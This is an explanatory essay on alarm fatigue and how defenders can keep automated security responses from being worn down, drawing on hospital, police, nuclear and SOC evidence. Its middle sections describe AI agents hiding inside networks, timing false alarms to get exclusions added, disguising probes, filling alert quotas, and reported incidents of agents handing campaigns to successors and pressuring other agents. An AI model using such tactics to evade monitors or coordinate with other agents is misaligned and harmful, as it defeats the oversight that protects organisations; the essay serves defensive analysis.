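According to Chismon, attackers get a clear signal when an attempt works and usually lose little when it fails, while defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's examples of a patch that takes down a company's remote access and a firewall rule that breaks part of its business. Chismon concludes that a person has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it.

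That is a good reason to hesitate before automating a disruptive response, but waiting for a person brings back the delay that pre-delegation was meant to remove. AI might help by quickly choosing a narrower, less disruptive response.

### Would an AI attacker be patient?

Patience is easiest to assume when the attacker is a criminal outside the network. A program that sends one trigger a night costs almost nothing to run, and the criminal can attack other companies in the meantime. Even if an analyst traces the triggers, the criminal may lose very little.

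An AI agent already hidden inside a network risks more by setting off alarms. Each one leaves a record and may lead a technician to inspect the machine, and the agent's best protection is that nobody is looking. If it can already reach its target, it gains nothing from them. It might also find an existing exclusion that lets it act without triggering anything.

The attacker may also face a deadline. Its operators could replace it with a newer model, shut it down to save money or discover it for an unrelated reason. Suppose an attack has a 20% chance of success while the automatic response is on and an 80% chance once it is off. Getting the response switched off takes six months and 31 triggers, each with a 2% chance of exposing the attacker, so the chance of staying hidden through all of them is about 53%. If exposure through the triggers were the only risk, waiting would give the attack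 about a 43% chance of success, more than double the chance of attacking at once.

If there is also a 15% chance each month that the operators replace or discover the agent for some other reason, it has only a 38% chance of lasting six months. Its overall chance of success falls to about 16%, so attacking at once is slightly better. With these invented figures, attacking at once becomes the better choice when the monthly risk exceeds about 12%. An agent could try to reduce this risk by setting off all 31 alarms in a week, but such a burst is much more likely to prompt an investigation.

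But the 2026 incidents show that a campaign can outlast the agents in it. In the Hugging Face case, the agent that set up the message board passed its research to a successor with a larger computing budget as its own budget ran low, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026). In AISI's test, one agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents followed them.

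Wijk and colleagues also found agents that took risks on behalf of the group. Some acted as recruiters, looking for agents with little budget left and pressing them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' chances on the test. An alarm-fatigue attack could use the same arrangement. Agents close to the end of their runs could set off the alarms, while a longer-lived agent stayed quiet until defenders switched off the automatic response. Catching one of the noisy agents would not necessarily end the campaign, so defenders could no longer rely on the usual assumption that exposure stops the attacker.

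But the campaign lasted less than a week. By the morning of 12 July many runs had ended, including those of every central coordinator the investigators identified, and the agents had found little that helped them fool the scorer. Activity against Hugging Face then dropped sharply. The group left more than 70,000 messages and files that investigators could read. The campaign is good evidence that agents can pass work on, but it doesn't show that they can keep a plan going for months without drawing attention.

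A patient attacker would also want defenders to attribute the alarms to something else. It could imitate an ordinary fault, so that the defender concludes the trigger is harmless. It could also imitate the AI hacking tools that the NCSC says are now common. An analyst who sees another crude probe from a well-known tool has little reason to suspect that it is part of a plan.

These disguises work by different routes. A defender who blames the alarms on a fault may add an exclusion, which is conditioning. If the defender blames other attackers, they know that the alarms are real and might tighten the response. Imitating other people's attacks is therefore better suited to overload or attrition, where the defender can believe every alarm and still be unable to sustain the response.

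### Three responses, from a laptop to a data centre

How easily an attacker can wear down a response depends on how often it fires, how much harm it does and to whom. The NCSC suggests judging automated defensive actions by their reach, impact, criticality, predictability and reversibility. Isolating one laptop does well on nearly all of these, because it affects one person and staff can undo it in minutes. Cutting a company off from the internet affects everyone who works there, and shutting down a data centre can affect thousands of organisations unconnected to the alarm.

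The figures in this table are invented, but the differences in scale between the three responses are realistic enough to be useful.

| | Isolating one laptop | Cutting a company off from the internet | Shutting down a data centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firings | 500 a year | 5 in ten years | None so far |
| Real attacks among them | 5 a year | 1 in ten years | Unknown |
| Cost of each firing | $200 | $1 million | $50 million |
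| Loss prevented if the attack is real | $100,000 | $20 million | $5 billion |
| Who bears most of the cost | One employee | The company and its customers | The data centre's customers |
| Induced alarms needed to make the response lose money | More than 2,000 in a year | More than 15 in ten years | No record to calculate from |

An attacker would need to induce five or six alarms a day before isolating laptops did the company as a whole more harm than good. A program could easily do that, but the company would see five times as many isolations as usual and probably ask why.

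The attacker rarely needs to get the response switched off for everyone, though. A finance director who loses a connection five times in a month will ask for an exemption, and an analyst can grant it in a few minutes without consulting anyone. The average cost of $200 is misleading because an hour of the director's time at the end of the quarter may be worth far more. Laptop isolation is therefore the easiest of the three responses to loosen for one chosen person, though the attacker gains only that person's machine.

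The internet cut-off is the easiest automatic response to lose altogether. Under the cost-loss rule, 16 induced alarms over ten years would be enough to justify giving it up, but in practice two in one month would probably be enough. Those two would cost $2 million, and every employee would notice them. The board would want to know who had agreed to automatic cut-offs, and the simplest way to calm everyone would be to require a manager's approval for future ones. Chismon says some board members would see little difference between an attack that takes down the company's computers and a defensive mistake that does the same, except that they can take their anger out on the defenders.

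Triggering the response would be difficult, because a company that authorises such a drastic step in advance will presumably require strong evidence of an attack, not just a few wrong passwords. Each firing will also prompt a serious investigation, which is much more likely to expose the attacker than isolating one more laptop would be. An AI that is good at hacking could help trigger the response, because a convincing fake attack needs many of the same skills as a real one. It is less clear how much it could help the attacker avoid exposure.

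### Why a response that almost never fires is different

Data centres are shut down too rarely for anyone to have a log of 500 earlier shutdowns, so the people who authorised the response had to judge in advance how often it would be right. Suppose they expected half of all shutdowns to be justified, and held that view about as firmly as if they had seen one justified shutdown and one false one. One false shutdown would lower their estimate to a third, and another would lower it to a quarter. By comparison, one more false alarm would lower the share of real attacks among the laptop isolations from 1% to 0.998%.

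Even an estimate of 25% would be far above the cut-off, which is 1% with the figures in the table. Under the cost-loss rule, the operator should therefore keep the automatic response after two false shutdowns. But by then the shutdowns would have caused $100 million of losses, and customers would be threatening to leave. The customers never agreed to the rule, and they can't check whether the $5 billion figure is sensible. This attrition puts pressure on the operator to loosen the response, and one false shutdown may be enough to make it do so.

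An attacker gets very few chances to cause a false shutdown, because investigators would examine everything that happened before it, including logs that nobody normally opens. A patient attacker might instead target the minor alarms that feed the shutdown. If the shutdown fires only when three detectors all trigger, a single exclusion in one of them could keep it from ever firing, and nobody would notice because it never fires in normal operation.

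The owners of a rarely triggered response can also loosen it without an attacker prompting them. They may fear the first false alarm so much that they raise the threshold in advance, add a delay (as Uber did with its test cars' brakes), or quietly require a phone call to someone who may be asleep. The people who authorised a data-centre shutdown may have left by the time it is needed, and their successors may not feel bound by the decision.

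Repeated false alarms are the main danger to the laptop response, and better alarm triage helps a good deal with them. The data centre's response is in more danger from the anticipation of a single false alarm, so the operator and its customers need to agree beforehand what they will do after a false shutdown.

### The case for worry and the case for confidence

People worried about AI attackers can point out that wearing defenders down doesn't require fooling them. An attacker who can trigger a company's most expensive response three times may not need to hide that the alarms are deliberate, because even good triage can't recover the losses. AI makes it easier to try this against hundreds of companies, most of which have never considered what they would do after a false alarm triggers such a response. The attacker can profit even if the attack fails against nearly all of them.

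The tools are also improving quickly. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that two AI models have now solved AISI's hardest simulated network for hacking tests, which has no planted flaw, and that the NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability". The noise that gives today's tools away may not last. Ajeya Cotra, who helped to investigate the Hugging Face attack, called it "a major warning shot" on her blog Planned Obsolescence and said it might be the last. If agents that nobody told to cooperate can divide up work within a few days, a deliberate campaign with months to prepare could presumably do better.

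One reason to doubt this threat is that an attacker this capable has easier options. In most cases where AI models reached real systems during tests in 2026, they got in by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. The NCSC says that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen. Wearing down a defender with false alarms takes weeks, leaves evidence and may fail for reasons the attacker never learns, whereas an exposed password works at once. Alarm fatigue will be more attractive against companies that close the easy routes, but those companies are also the most likely to investigate an unexplained alarm.

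Time can also help the defender. The earliest of Anthropic's four incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it in August by reviewing old records. If a defender keeps its records, it can search them again with better methods, and a campaign that has to stay disguised for six months must withstand each of those searches. An agent that sets off 31 alarms risks someone later comparing them.

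For the attackers of 2026, the evidence favours the confident view that pre-delegated defences would hold. Those attackers were noisy and hurried, and the longest campaign among the main test incidents lasted days. But most of that evidence concerns conditioning, which needs patience and a good disguise. There is much less evidence about attrition, where three well-made fake attacks in a month might be enough to make defenders switch off an automatic internet cut-off, and where the defender's own AI can do little to reduce the losses from each false alarm.

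## How can defenders cut false alarms without opening a gap?

The best approach is to make each false alarm easier to handle and explain, and to loosen the detection itself last, narrowly and for a limited time. If defenders leave a noisy alarm alone, people stop answering it, and an attacker who can trigger an automatic response can easily disrupt the business. But if defenders loosen the alarm whenever somebody complains, an attacker can weaken it by causing false alarms until somebody does.

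Until December 2000, police in Salt Lake City, Utah, sent officers to burglar alarms without asking for any confirmation, and more than 99% of the calls were false. According to the Salt Lake City Police Department's *The False Alarm Solution* (2001), officers were growing complacent and took up to 40 minutes on average to arrive, far too long to catch a burglar.

### A second sensor that fails for different reasons

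A defence can wait for two sensors to agree before it does anything disruptive. This weakens all three routes, because defenders have fewer alarms to read, dismiss or respond to, and an attacker has to trigger both sensors to cause a false alarm.

Suppose each sensor has a 2% chance of a false alarm on any night and a 95% chance of catching an intruder. If the sensors fail independently, the rule for combining them makes a large difference:

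| When the defence responds | False alarms | Chance of catching an intruder |
|---|---|---|
| The only sensor triggers | About 7 a year | 95% |
| Both of two sensors trigger | About 1 in 7 years | 90% |
| Any two of three sensors trigger | About 1 in 2 years | 99% |

Responding only when two sensors both raise an alarm almost eliminates false alarms, but it lets an attacker stop the response by defeating either sensor or getting an exclusion added to it. If the response instead requires alarms from any two of three sensors, the attacker has to defeat two.

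These figures assume that the sensors' false alarms are independent, but a storm that rattles both the door and the window will trigger both sensors. Hospital monitors can pair more independent sensors. If a monitor loses the heart rhythm from the chest electrodes, it can check for a pulse through the finger clip, which a loose electrode doesn't affect. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient* describes an intensive care unit that turned this feature on for the alarm that signals a stopped heart.

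Burglar alarm companies have tried weaker kinds of confirmation. Some listen through a microphone after a sensor triggers, and call the police if they hear something suspicious. In London and three American police departments, 80% to 96% of the alarms that companies had checked this way were still false, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's guide for police departments, *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*. Phoning the owner on two numbers reduces calls to the police by about 25% to 40%, but an owner who is out of town can't tell whether someone is in the house.

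Waiting for a second sensor also delays the response. By 2012 British police chiefs had decided to respond only to confirmed alarms, and a second trigger that showed movement inside the building could count as confirmation. In Athens this rule would have helped the thief, because the next sensor was in the room with the paintings. A single trigger should therefore still start a limited response at once, such as a camera recording or a guard's visit.

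### Sending someone cheaper first

The largest real-world trial of a limited first response is a policy called *verified response*. Police go to a burglar alarm only after somebody has seen signs of a break-in, in person or on camera. A private guard usually makes the first visit. Alarms that a person sets off by hand, such as a bank teller's panic button, are exempt.

Salt Lake City adopted the policy in December 2000. Its police department's *verified response summary* records 9,439 responses to alarms in 2000 and 898 in 2001. The guide for police departments gives a typical reduction of around 90%, but that figure fits only the most successful cities. *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020) gives figures for eight cities. Over two years, false alarms reported to the police fell by 97% in Milwaukee and 92%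 in Salt Lake City, but by only 8% in Aurora and 7% in Broomfield, both in Colorado.

Sending a private guard to check an alarm first can be faster and cheaper than sending police. Blackstone and colleagues write that guards typically arrive in 6 to 15 minutes. In Southern California, police took an average of two and a half hours to reach an unconfirmed alarm, but came within 10 minutes once a guard had reported a burglary. A guard costs about 47% of a police officer's wage.

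The policy's effect on burglary is less certain. Critics feared that it would encourage burglars. Blackstone and colleagues compared Salt Lake City with a weighted mix of similar cities that had not adopted verified response, and found 26% fewer burglaries than the comparison predicted. The city's own early counts changed little. American City & County's *Salt Lake Police Cut False Alarms By 90 Percent* reports a 3% rise in the second year, and a 1.9% fall for 2001 after shoplifting and other thefts that had been counted as burglaries were removed. The 26% figure depends heavily on an estimate of what would have happened in one city without the policy, so the evidence against a surge in burglary is stronger than the evidence for a large fall.

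According to the police summary, the number of valid alarms the police answered fell from 64 in 2000 to 5 in 2001, about as steeply as the total. If guards had filtered out only the false alarms, the valid ones should have remained. The police may have started to record a burglary reported by a guard as an ordinary crime in progress rather than a valid alarm. Some burglars may also have left before anyone confirmed the break-in. The summary doesn't show which explanation is right, so any organisation that copies the policy should track what happens to both its real and false alarms.

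Verified response mostly protects the police from attrition. The owner now pays for the visits, so an attacker who sets off the alarm five nights in a row may still lead the owner to cancel them. It does little against conditioning if the guard checks badly, since the guard in Athens was already on site.

On a computer network, the equivalent is to block one connection or suspend one program before isolating a whole server. The earlier worked example showed, on paper, how much harder it is for false alarms to make defenders loosen or switch off a less disruptive response, but there seems to be no network trial as large as the police trial. The less disruptive response also has to hold the intruder for long enough, so defenders need a rule for moving to the more disruptive one when more evidence arrives.

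### Fewer notices, with the detector still running

A detector can keep recording everything while sending people fewer alerts, which mainly helps against overload. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* describes a medical intensive care unit that silenced the alarm sound for a common kind of extra heartbeat but kept the visual alert. For low blood oxygen, the unit lengthened the delay before the sound from 10 seconds to 15, which gives a brief dip time to correct itself. It also lowered the limit from 90% to 88%, which does loosen detection, because a patient who stays at 89% no longer sets off the alarm.

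Such changes don't always work. In the pilot that added the finger-clip check, the hospital also adjusted alarm limits, delayed some alarms, disabled a duplicate alarm and retrained the nurses. According to the study's title, this was insufficient to improve alarm fatigue. *Understanding heart rate alarm adjustment in the intensive care units* found that staff had changed the heart-rate limits for only half of the patients, and that the changes were typically "reactive, ineffective, and too late". But *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* cites a study in which alarm fatigue and false alarms both fell after nurses learned to set alarms for individual patients.

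The best evidence from computer security comes from *Ruling the Unruly*, whose researchers worked with a commercial SOC. The paper proposes six principles for writing detection rules, two of which directly limit the number of alarms. A rule can send at most one alarm per source address in a set period, such as a minute. It can also check whether an attack succeeded before sending an alarm, for example by checking whether the server granted or refused the request.

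An experienced analyst at the SOC rewrote some of its noisiest rules to follow the principles. Over 27 days in production, the new versions raised 167,245 fewer alarms than the old ones, a 98% reduction. On a standard set of recorded attacks, they still caught every successful attack that the old rules caught.

The production trial is better evidence about noise than about missed attacks. The SOC had recorded 42 incidents in 390 days at two of its clients, so at that rate the 27-day trial would include only about three. A rule that had lost a tenth of its detections could easily pass such a test. The 98% figure also applies only to the rewritten rules, which the researchers had chosen because they were noisy.

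The rewritten rules also stopped reporting some failed attacks, including an attempt to guess passwords and scans that found no open ports. Analysts will be glad to stop getting these alerts, but a patient attacker's probes would show up among them. A SOC that makes this change should still log the failed attacks and check the log periodically for repeated attempts.

Switching off old rules can leave attacks undetected, though many SOCs do it. At the SOC in the study, 10 of the 42 incidents were detected only by rules that nobody had updated for more than two years. The researchers recommend exceptions for harmless software, but warn that attackers who know about an exception can use it if they control the characteristic it depends on.

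Logging alone also depends on somebody reading the log. Security Sales & Integration's *Supervision Is Never Optional in Central Station Monitoring* (2026) gives the example of a fire alarm panel that stopped sending its automatic test signal. The monitoring software detected this, but someone had set the account to "log only", so nobody acted for months.

### Ranking alarms, and what happens below the line

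Ranking keeps every alarm and changes the order in which people read them. In *risk-based alerting*, software scores each alarm partly by what else has been happening at the same time, and analysts start at the top. Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, tested five clues that an alarm is real:

- its detection rule has a high severity level
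- the same machine has raised many alarms within about a minute
- the machine has raised several different kinds of alarm within about an hour
- this kind of alarm is rare
- this kind of alarm comes at irregular times

They tested the clues on eight sets of labelled alarms, seven from simulated networks and one from a real company. For each set, they combined the clues using weights derived from the other seven. On average, the combined score ranked a randomly chosen real alarm above a randomly chosen false one 92% of the time, compared with 72% for severity alone. In the two sets where real alarms were scarcest, an analyst reading only the top 10% by combined score would have found 43 of 44 real alarms in one and 50 of 51 in the other. Reading the top 10% by severity, the analyst would have found about 29 and 8.

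This is a strong result for a method that needs no training and little computing power. The software doesn't learn from analysts' dismissals, so an attacker can't condition it the way they might condition an AI triage agent. But an attacker can still manipulate two of the clues, rarity and irregularity. Setting off the same alarm at the same time every night makes it common and regular, which lowers its score. These were also the weakest clues. Neither did significantly better than chance on its own, and leaving out both made little difference to the combined score, so a defender worried about patient attackers can drop them.

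Uetz and colleagues note that attackers could also leave long gaps between the steps of a break-in, or cause alarming but unrelated trouble elsewhere. They did not measure whether analysts became less tired. Their best version scores each alarm using the alarms before and after it, so the score isn't final for about half an hour. That is fine for a queue of alarms, but too slow for a response that has to act within two minutes. A version that used only earlier alarms performed 17% worse.

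Reviewing only the ten highest-ranked alarms can go wrong, as Moon, Kim and Pyeon (2026) show in *Where the Numbers Come From*. They replayed recorded attacks through a detector that maps which programs started which others and which files they touched, then limited how many alarms would reach an analyst.

In a recording called THEIA E5, the detector raised 24 alarms, two of which were labelled as part of an attack. A cap of ten alarms in any 24 hours blocked seven alarms, including both real ones, and the 17 that got through were all false. Four of the five models in the detector had flagged the attack, but earlier alarms had already filled the quota. A cap of 20 let both real alarms through.

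In another recording, CADETS E5, the same limit of ten cut 72 alarms to 15 and still caught both attack campaigns, while a version of the system built around a limit of five missed both. Moon and colleagues stress that THEIA E5 is a counterexample and can't be used to estimate a failure rate, since its two real alarms came from a single episode. But a defender can't tell in advance whether next week's activity will resemble CADETS E5 or THEIA E5.

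Nobody in THEIA E5 was trying to fill the quota. An attacker who knew that the quota was first-come, first-served would need to trigger only ten alarms in the morning to hide whatever happened in the afternoon. Filling a larger quota may not be hard either. In a third recording, the researchers added 5,000 events to each attack, and the average number of false alarms rose from 36 to 3,447.

Some limit on how many alarms analysts read is unavoidable, because they have only so many hours. The safest kind limits what they read each day and deletes nothing. Separate limits for different kinds of alarm, like those described earlier for floods, stop one noisy kind from using up the whole allowance. Reaching a limit should also raise an alarm, and reading a random sample of the alarms left unread makes it harder for attackers to rely on going unnoticed among them.

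### Treating an unexplained alarm as a possible probe

These measures do little about an alarm that goes off repeatedly for no apparent reason. The most direct remedy for conditioning is to find out what is triggering the alarm.

US rules require companies that hold the most sensitive nuclear material to resolve the "nature and cause" of alarms in the systems that keep track of it, according to *Alarm resolution*, a page of eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A guard's report that nobody was there does not establish what kind of alarm it was or what caused it.

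The person who checks an alarm can log one of three outcomes instead of "false alarm": a cause confirmed by a test, a likely cause, or no cause found. Defenders can then count only confirmed causes as grounds for loosening the automatic response. Alarms that an attacker induces without leaving a trace would not count towards switching the sensor off, no matter how many there were.

An attacker could respond by planting an innocent explanation for the alarms, such as a cat on the balcony or a program with the same name as the backup software. Defenders therefore need to test the explanation in a way that could prove it wrong. If the cat is responsible, the alarms should stop when it is indoors. If the sensor is faulty, it should go off just as often when a guard sits quietly beside the door. A thief would probably stay away while the guard was there, and the alarms would stop.

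No study seems to have measured how well such investigations work against deliberate false alarms. The argument for them relies on the arithmetic of exposure, anecdotes like that of the inspector who guessed why thousands of telephone lines had gone dead, and the Athens case, where trying the door handle might have been enough. Investigations are also expensive, and some alarms stay unexplained even when researchers have years of records, as at the American supercomputing centre.

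A SOC can't investigate every alarm. Alarms that repeat deserve priority, as do alarms that could lead somebody to ask for an exclusion, because an attacker is waiting for that request. Investigating a few others at random makes the attacker's risk harder to predict.

### Who should be allowed to loosen a response?

The guard in Athens could disable an alarm on his own, at night, after hours of pointless trips to the same door. He had the most to gain from silencing it and knew the least about what else might be happening. A guard should be able to request a change like that, but a second person who isn't tired of the alarm should have to approve it.

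eCFR's *Requirements for physical protection of licensed activities in nuclear power reactors* bars an alarm operator at an American nuclear power plant from changing the status of a detection point unless the operator in a second alarm station knows and agrees. An attacker then has to wear down both operators. The protection is weaker if both have heard the same false alarms all night, or if one approves whatever the other asks for. For a change that will outlast the shift, it makes sense to get approval from someone who would be held responsible for a successful attack.

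Requiring two people to approve every change would cause problems at night. A reasonable compromise lets the person on duty switch to a less disruptive response for a few hours, but requires them to wait for working hours and get a second person's approval before adding exclusions, raising thresholds or switching a response off. Tightening a response can also disrupt people, but it is easier to reverse, so one person can usually do it alone.

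Defenders need a substitute safeguard even when they pause an automatic response briefly. The break-ins in Athens and at the supercomputing centre each took only minutes, so a prepared attacker could break in several times during a one-hour pause. The nuclear rules require plants to make up for broken security equipment with measures that protect equally well, such as having someone sit by a door while its sensor is off. The substitute should start before the pause does, and someone should be responsible for ending it. Y-12 relied on substitutes for so long that they became a way to avoid cheap repairs.

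Defenders should also set an expiry date whenever they loosen a rule or response, because exclusions otherwise tend to last for years, as they do in the Sigma collection. An exclusion that lasts 30 days gives an attacker about a thirty-sixth as much time as one that lasts three years. An attacker who waits a year so that nobody connects the alarms with the intrusion could also find that the exclusion has expired.

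An expiry date on an exclusion can fail in two ways. If the exclusion lapses at midnight on a Saturday, the false alarms return when the people who could fix them are away, and whoever is on duty will want a more permanent exclusion. And if renewal takes one click, people will renew the exclusion without checking whether it is still needed. The expiry date should fall in working hours, and renewal should require as much evidence as the original request.

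Finally, defenders have to check that an automatic response still works when they turn it back on. A sensor may have lost its power supply while the response was off, or a technician may have restored the alarm without reconnecting it to the lock. The nuclear rules call for a test before equipment returns to service after a repair. A useful test of an automatic response starts with a harmless trigger and includes the action itself, because an alarm on a screen doesn't prove that the software can still isolate a machine.

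### Why somebody must be able to override it

An automatic response that nobody can stop is also risky. It can misfire in ways its designers never considered, and the damage may continue for as long as it stays on. An attacker might even get it to isolate the machines of the people trying to help. Microsoft excludes the built-in Administrator account from lockout for much the same reason.

The best-known example is from the Soviet Union on 26 September 1983, when early-warning satellites reported a missile launch from the United States, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had no confirmation from ground radar, and he thought a real first strike would involve far more than five missiles. He told his superiors it was a false alarm. Sunlight on high clouds had apparently set off the satellite warnings.

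Petrov didn't control any weapons, but others would have acted on an assessment that included his report. An automatic response would not have taken his doubts into account. He rejected only that night's warning, and didn't raise the threshold for the next one or switch off the satellites. Defenders can likewise let a person stop a single automatic response without changing the rule that triggered it.

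His reasoning was far from certain, and he later said he had put the odds at about even. An opponent who knew that Soviet officers would dismiss a small attack could have planned one. Attackers can therefore exploit overrides too, so repeated overrides of the same response should prompt the same investigation as repeated alarms.

Whether a person should be able to override an automatic response before or after it happens depends on whether the response can be undone. If software isolates a laptop by mistake, staff can reconnect it in minutes, so the software can act first and let a person reverse it. Nobody can call back a nuclear missile, so a person has to decide before launch, even though that takes time. A data centre shutdown is only partly reversible, because staff can restart the machines but can't undo the interruption to customers. A short hold before the shutdown may be worth the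 delay, provided that the shutdown goes ahead if nobody answers. Otherwise an attacker could prevent it by keeping the right person from responding.

### One noisy response, from complaint to exclusion

Suppose a company's software isolates its main file server whenever one program rewrites more than 500 files in a minute, as ransomware does when it encrypts them. In an ordinary year this happens about 12 times, always as a false alarm, and each isolation costs $2,000 in lost work, or about $24,000 a year. The company expects one real attack every four years and thinks isolation would save it $400,000 each time. That averages $100,000 a year, so the automatic response is well worth having.

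The head of accounts complains that the server has gone offline six times in two weeks, mostly around ten at night while her team was closing the books. She wants the isolation switched off. The analyst on duty finds in the log that five of the six isolations are of a new kind. The complaint is justified, because five more isolations every two weeks would bring the annual total to 142 and the cost to $284,000, nearly three times what the response saves.

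The analyst can't switch off the isolation or write an exclusion alone, but can replace the isolation with a less disruptive response for the next 48 hours, and a colleague agrees. The software will now suspend the program that is rewriting files and leave the server connected. Before making the switch, they set the server to copy its files every ten minutes to storage that its own accounts can't alter, so a mistake should lose about ten minutes of work. The detector keeps running at the same threshold.

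On Tuesday they compare the six alarms. Five came from the backup program, which the system's scheduler had started at ten o'clock, and the first of these came the night after an upgrade. The new version rewrites old files to compress them. When a technician runs it on a test server, the alarm goes off, which confirms the cause of these five.

The sixth alarm came at 3:12 on a Sunday morning. The program had the same name as the backup software, but it ran from a folder that any user can write to, under the account of an employee who said she was asleep. The team could easily have counted this alarm with the others. They reset her password, saved the logs and searched the other servers for the same program, but did not find it. They recorded "no cause found" in the log and left the case open.

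The analyst first drafts an exclusion that makes the detector ignore any program with the backup software's name, which would have covered Sunday's program too. The final version applies only if the program runs from its own protected folder, has the vendor's digital signature, uses the backup account and runs on this server between ten and midnight. An intruder would need administrator rights to meet those conditions. The backup normally rewrites about 40,000 of the server's two million files, so the exclusion also stops applying once the program has rewritten 60,000. Someone who took over the backup program could still do damage, but couldn't encrypt the whole server without triggering the response.

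On Wednesday the head of the SOC and the manager responsible for the server both sign. The team restores full isolation and tests it with a harmless program that rewrites dummy files. The server goes offline, as it should. They give the test program the same name as the backup software and run it again, and the server still goes offline. That night the real backup runs without interruption. The ten-minute copies continue for as long as the exclusion lasts.

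The exclusion expires after 30 days, at ten on a weekday morning, and renewing it requires a new test and both signatures. In the third week, the vendor releases an update that limits the backup to 300 files a minute. The team installs it, lets the exclusion lapse and repeats the test with the dummy files. The backup no longer needs an exclusion, and only the Sunday morning alarm remains unexplained.
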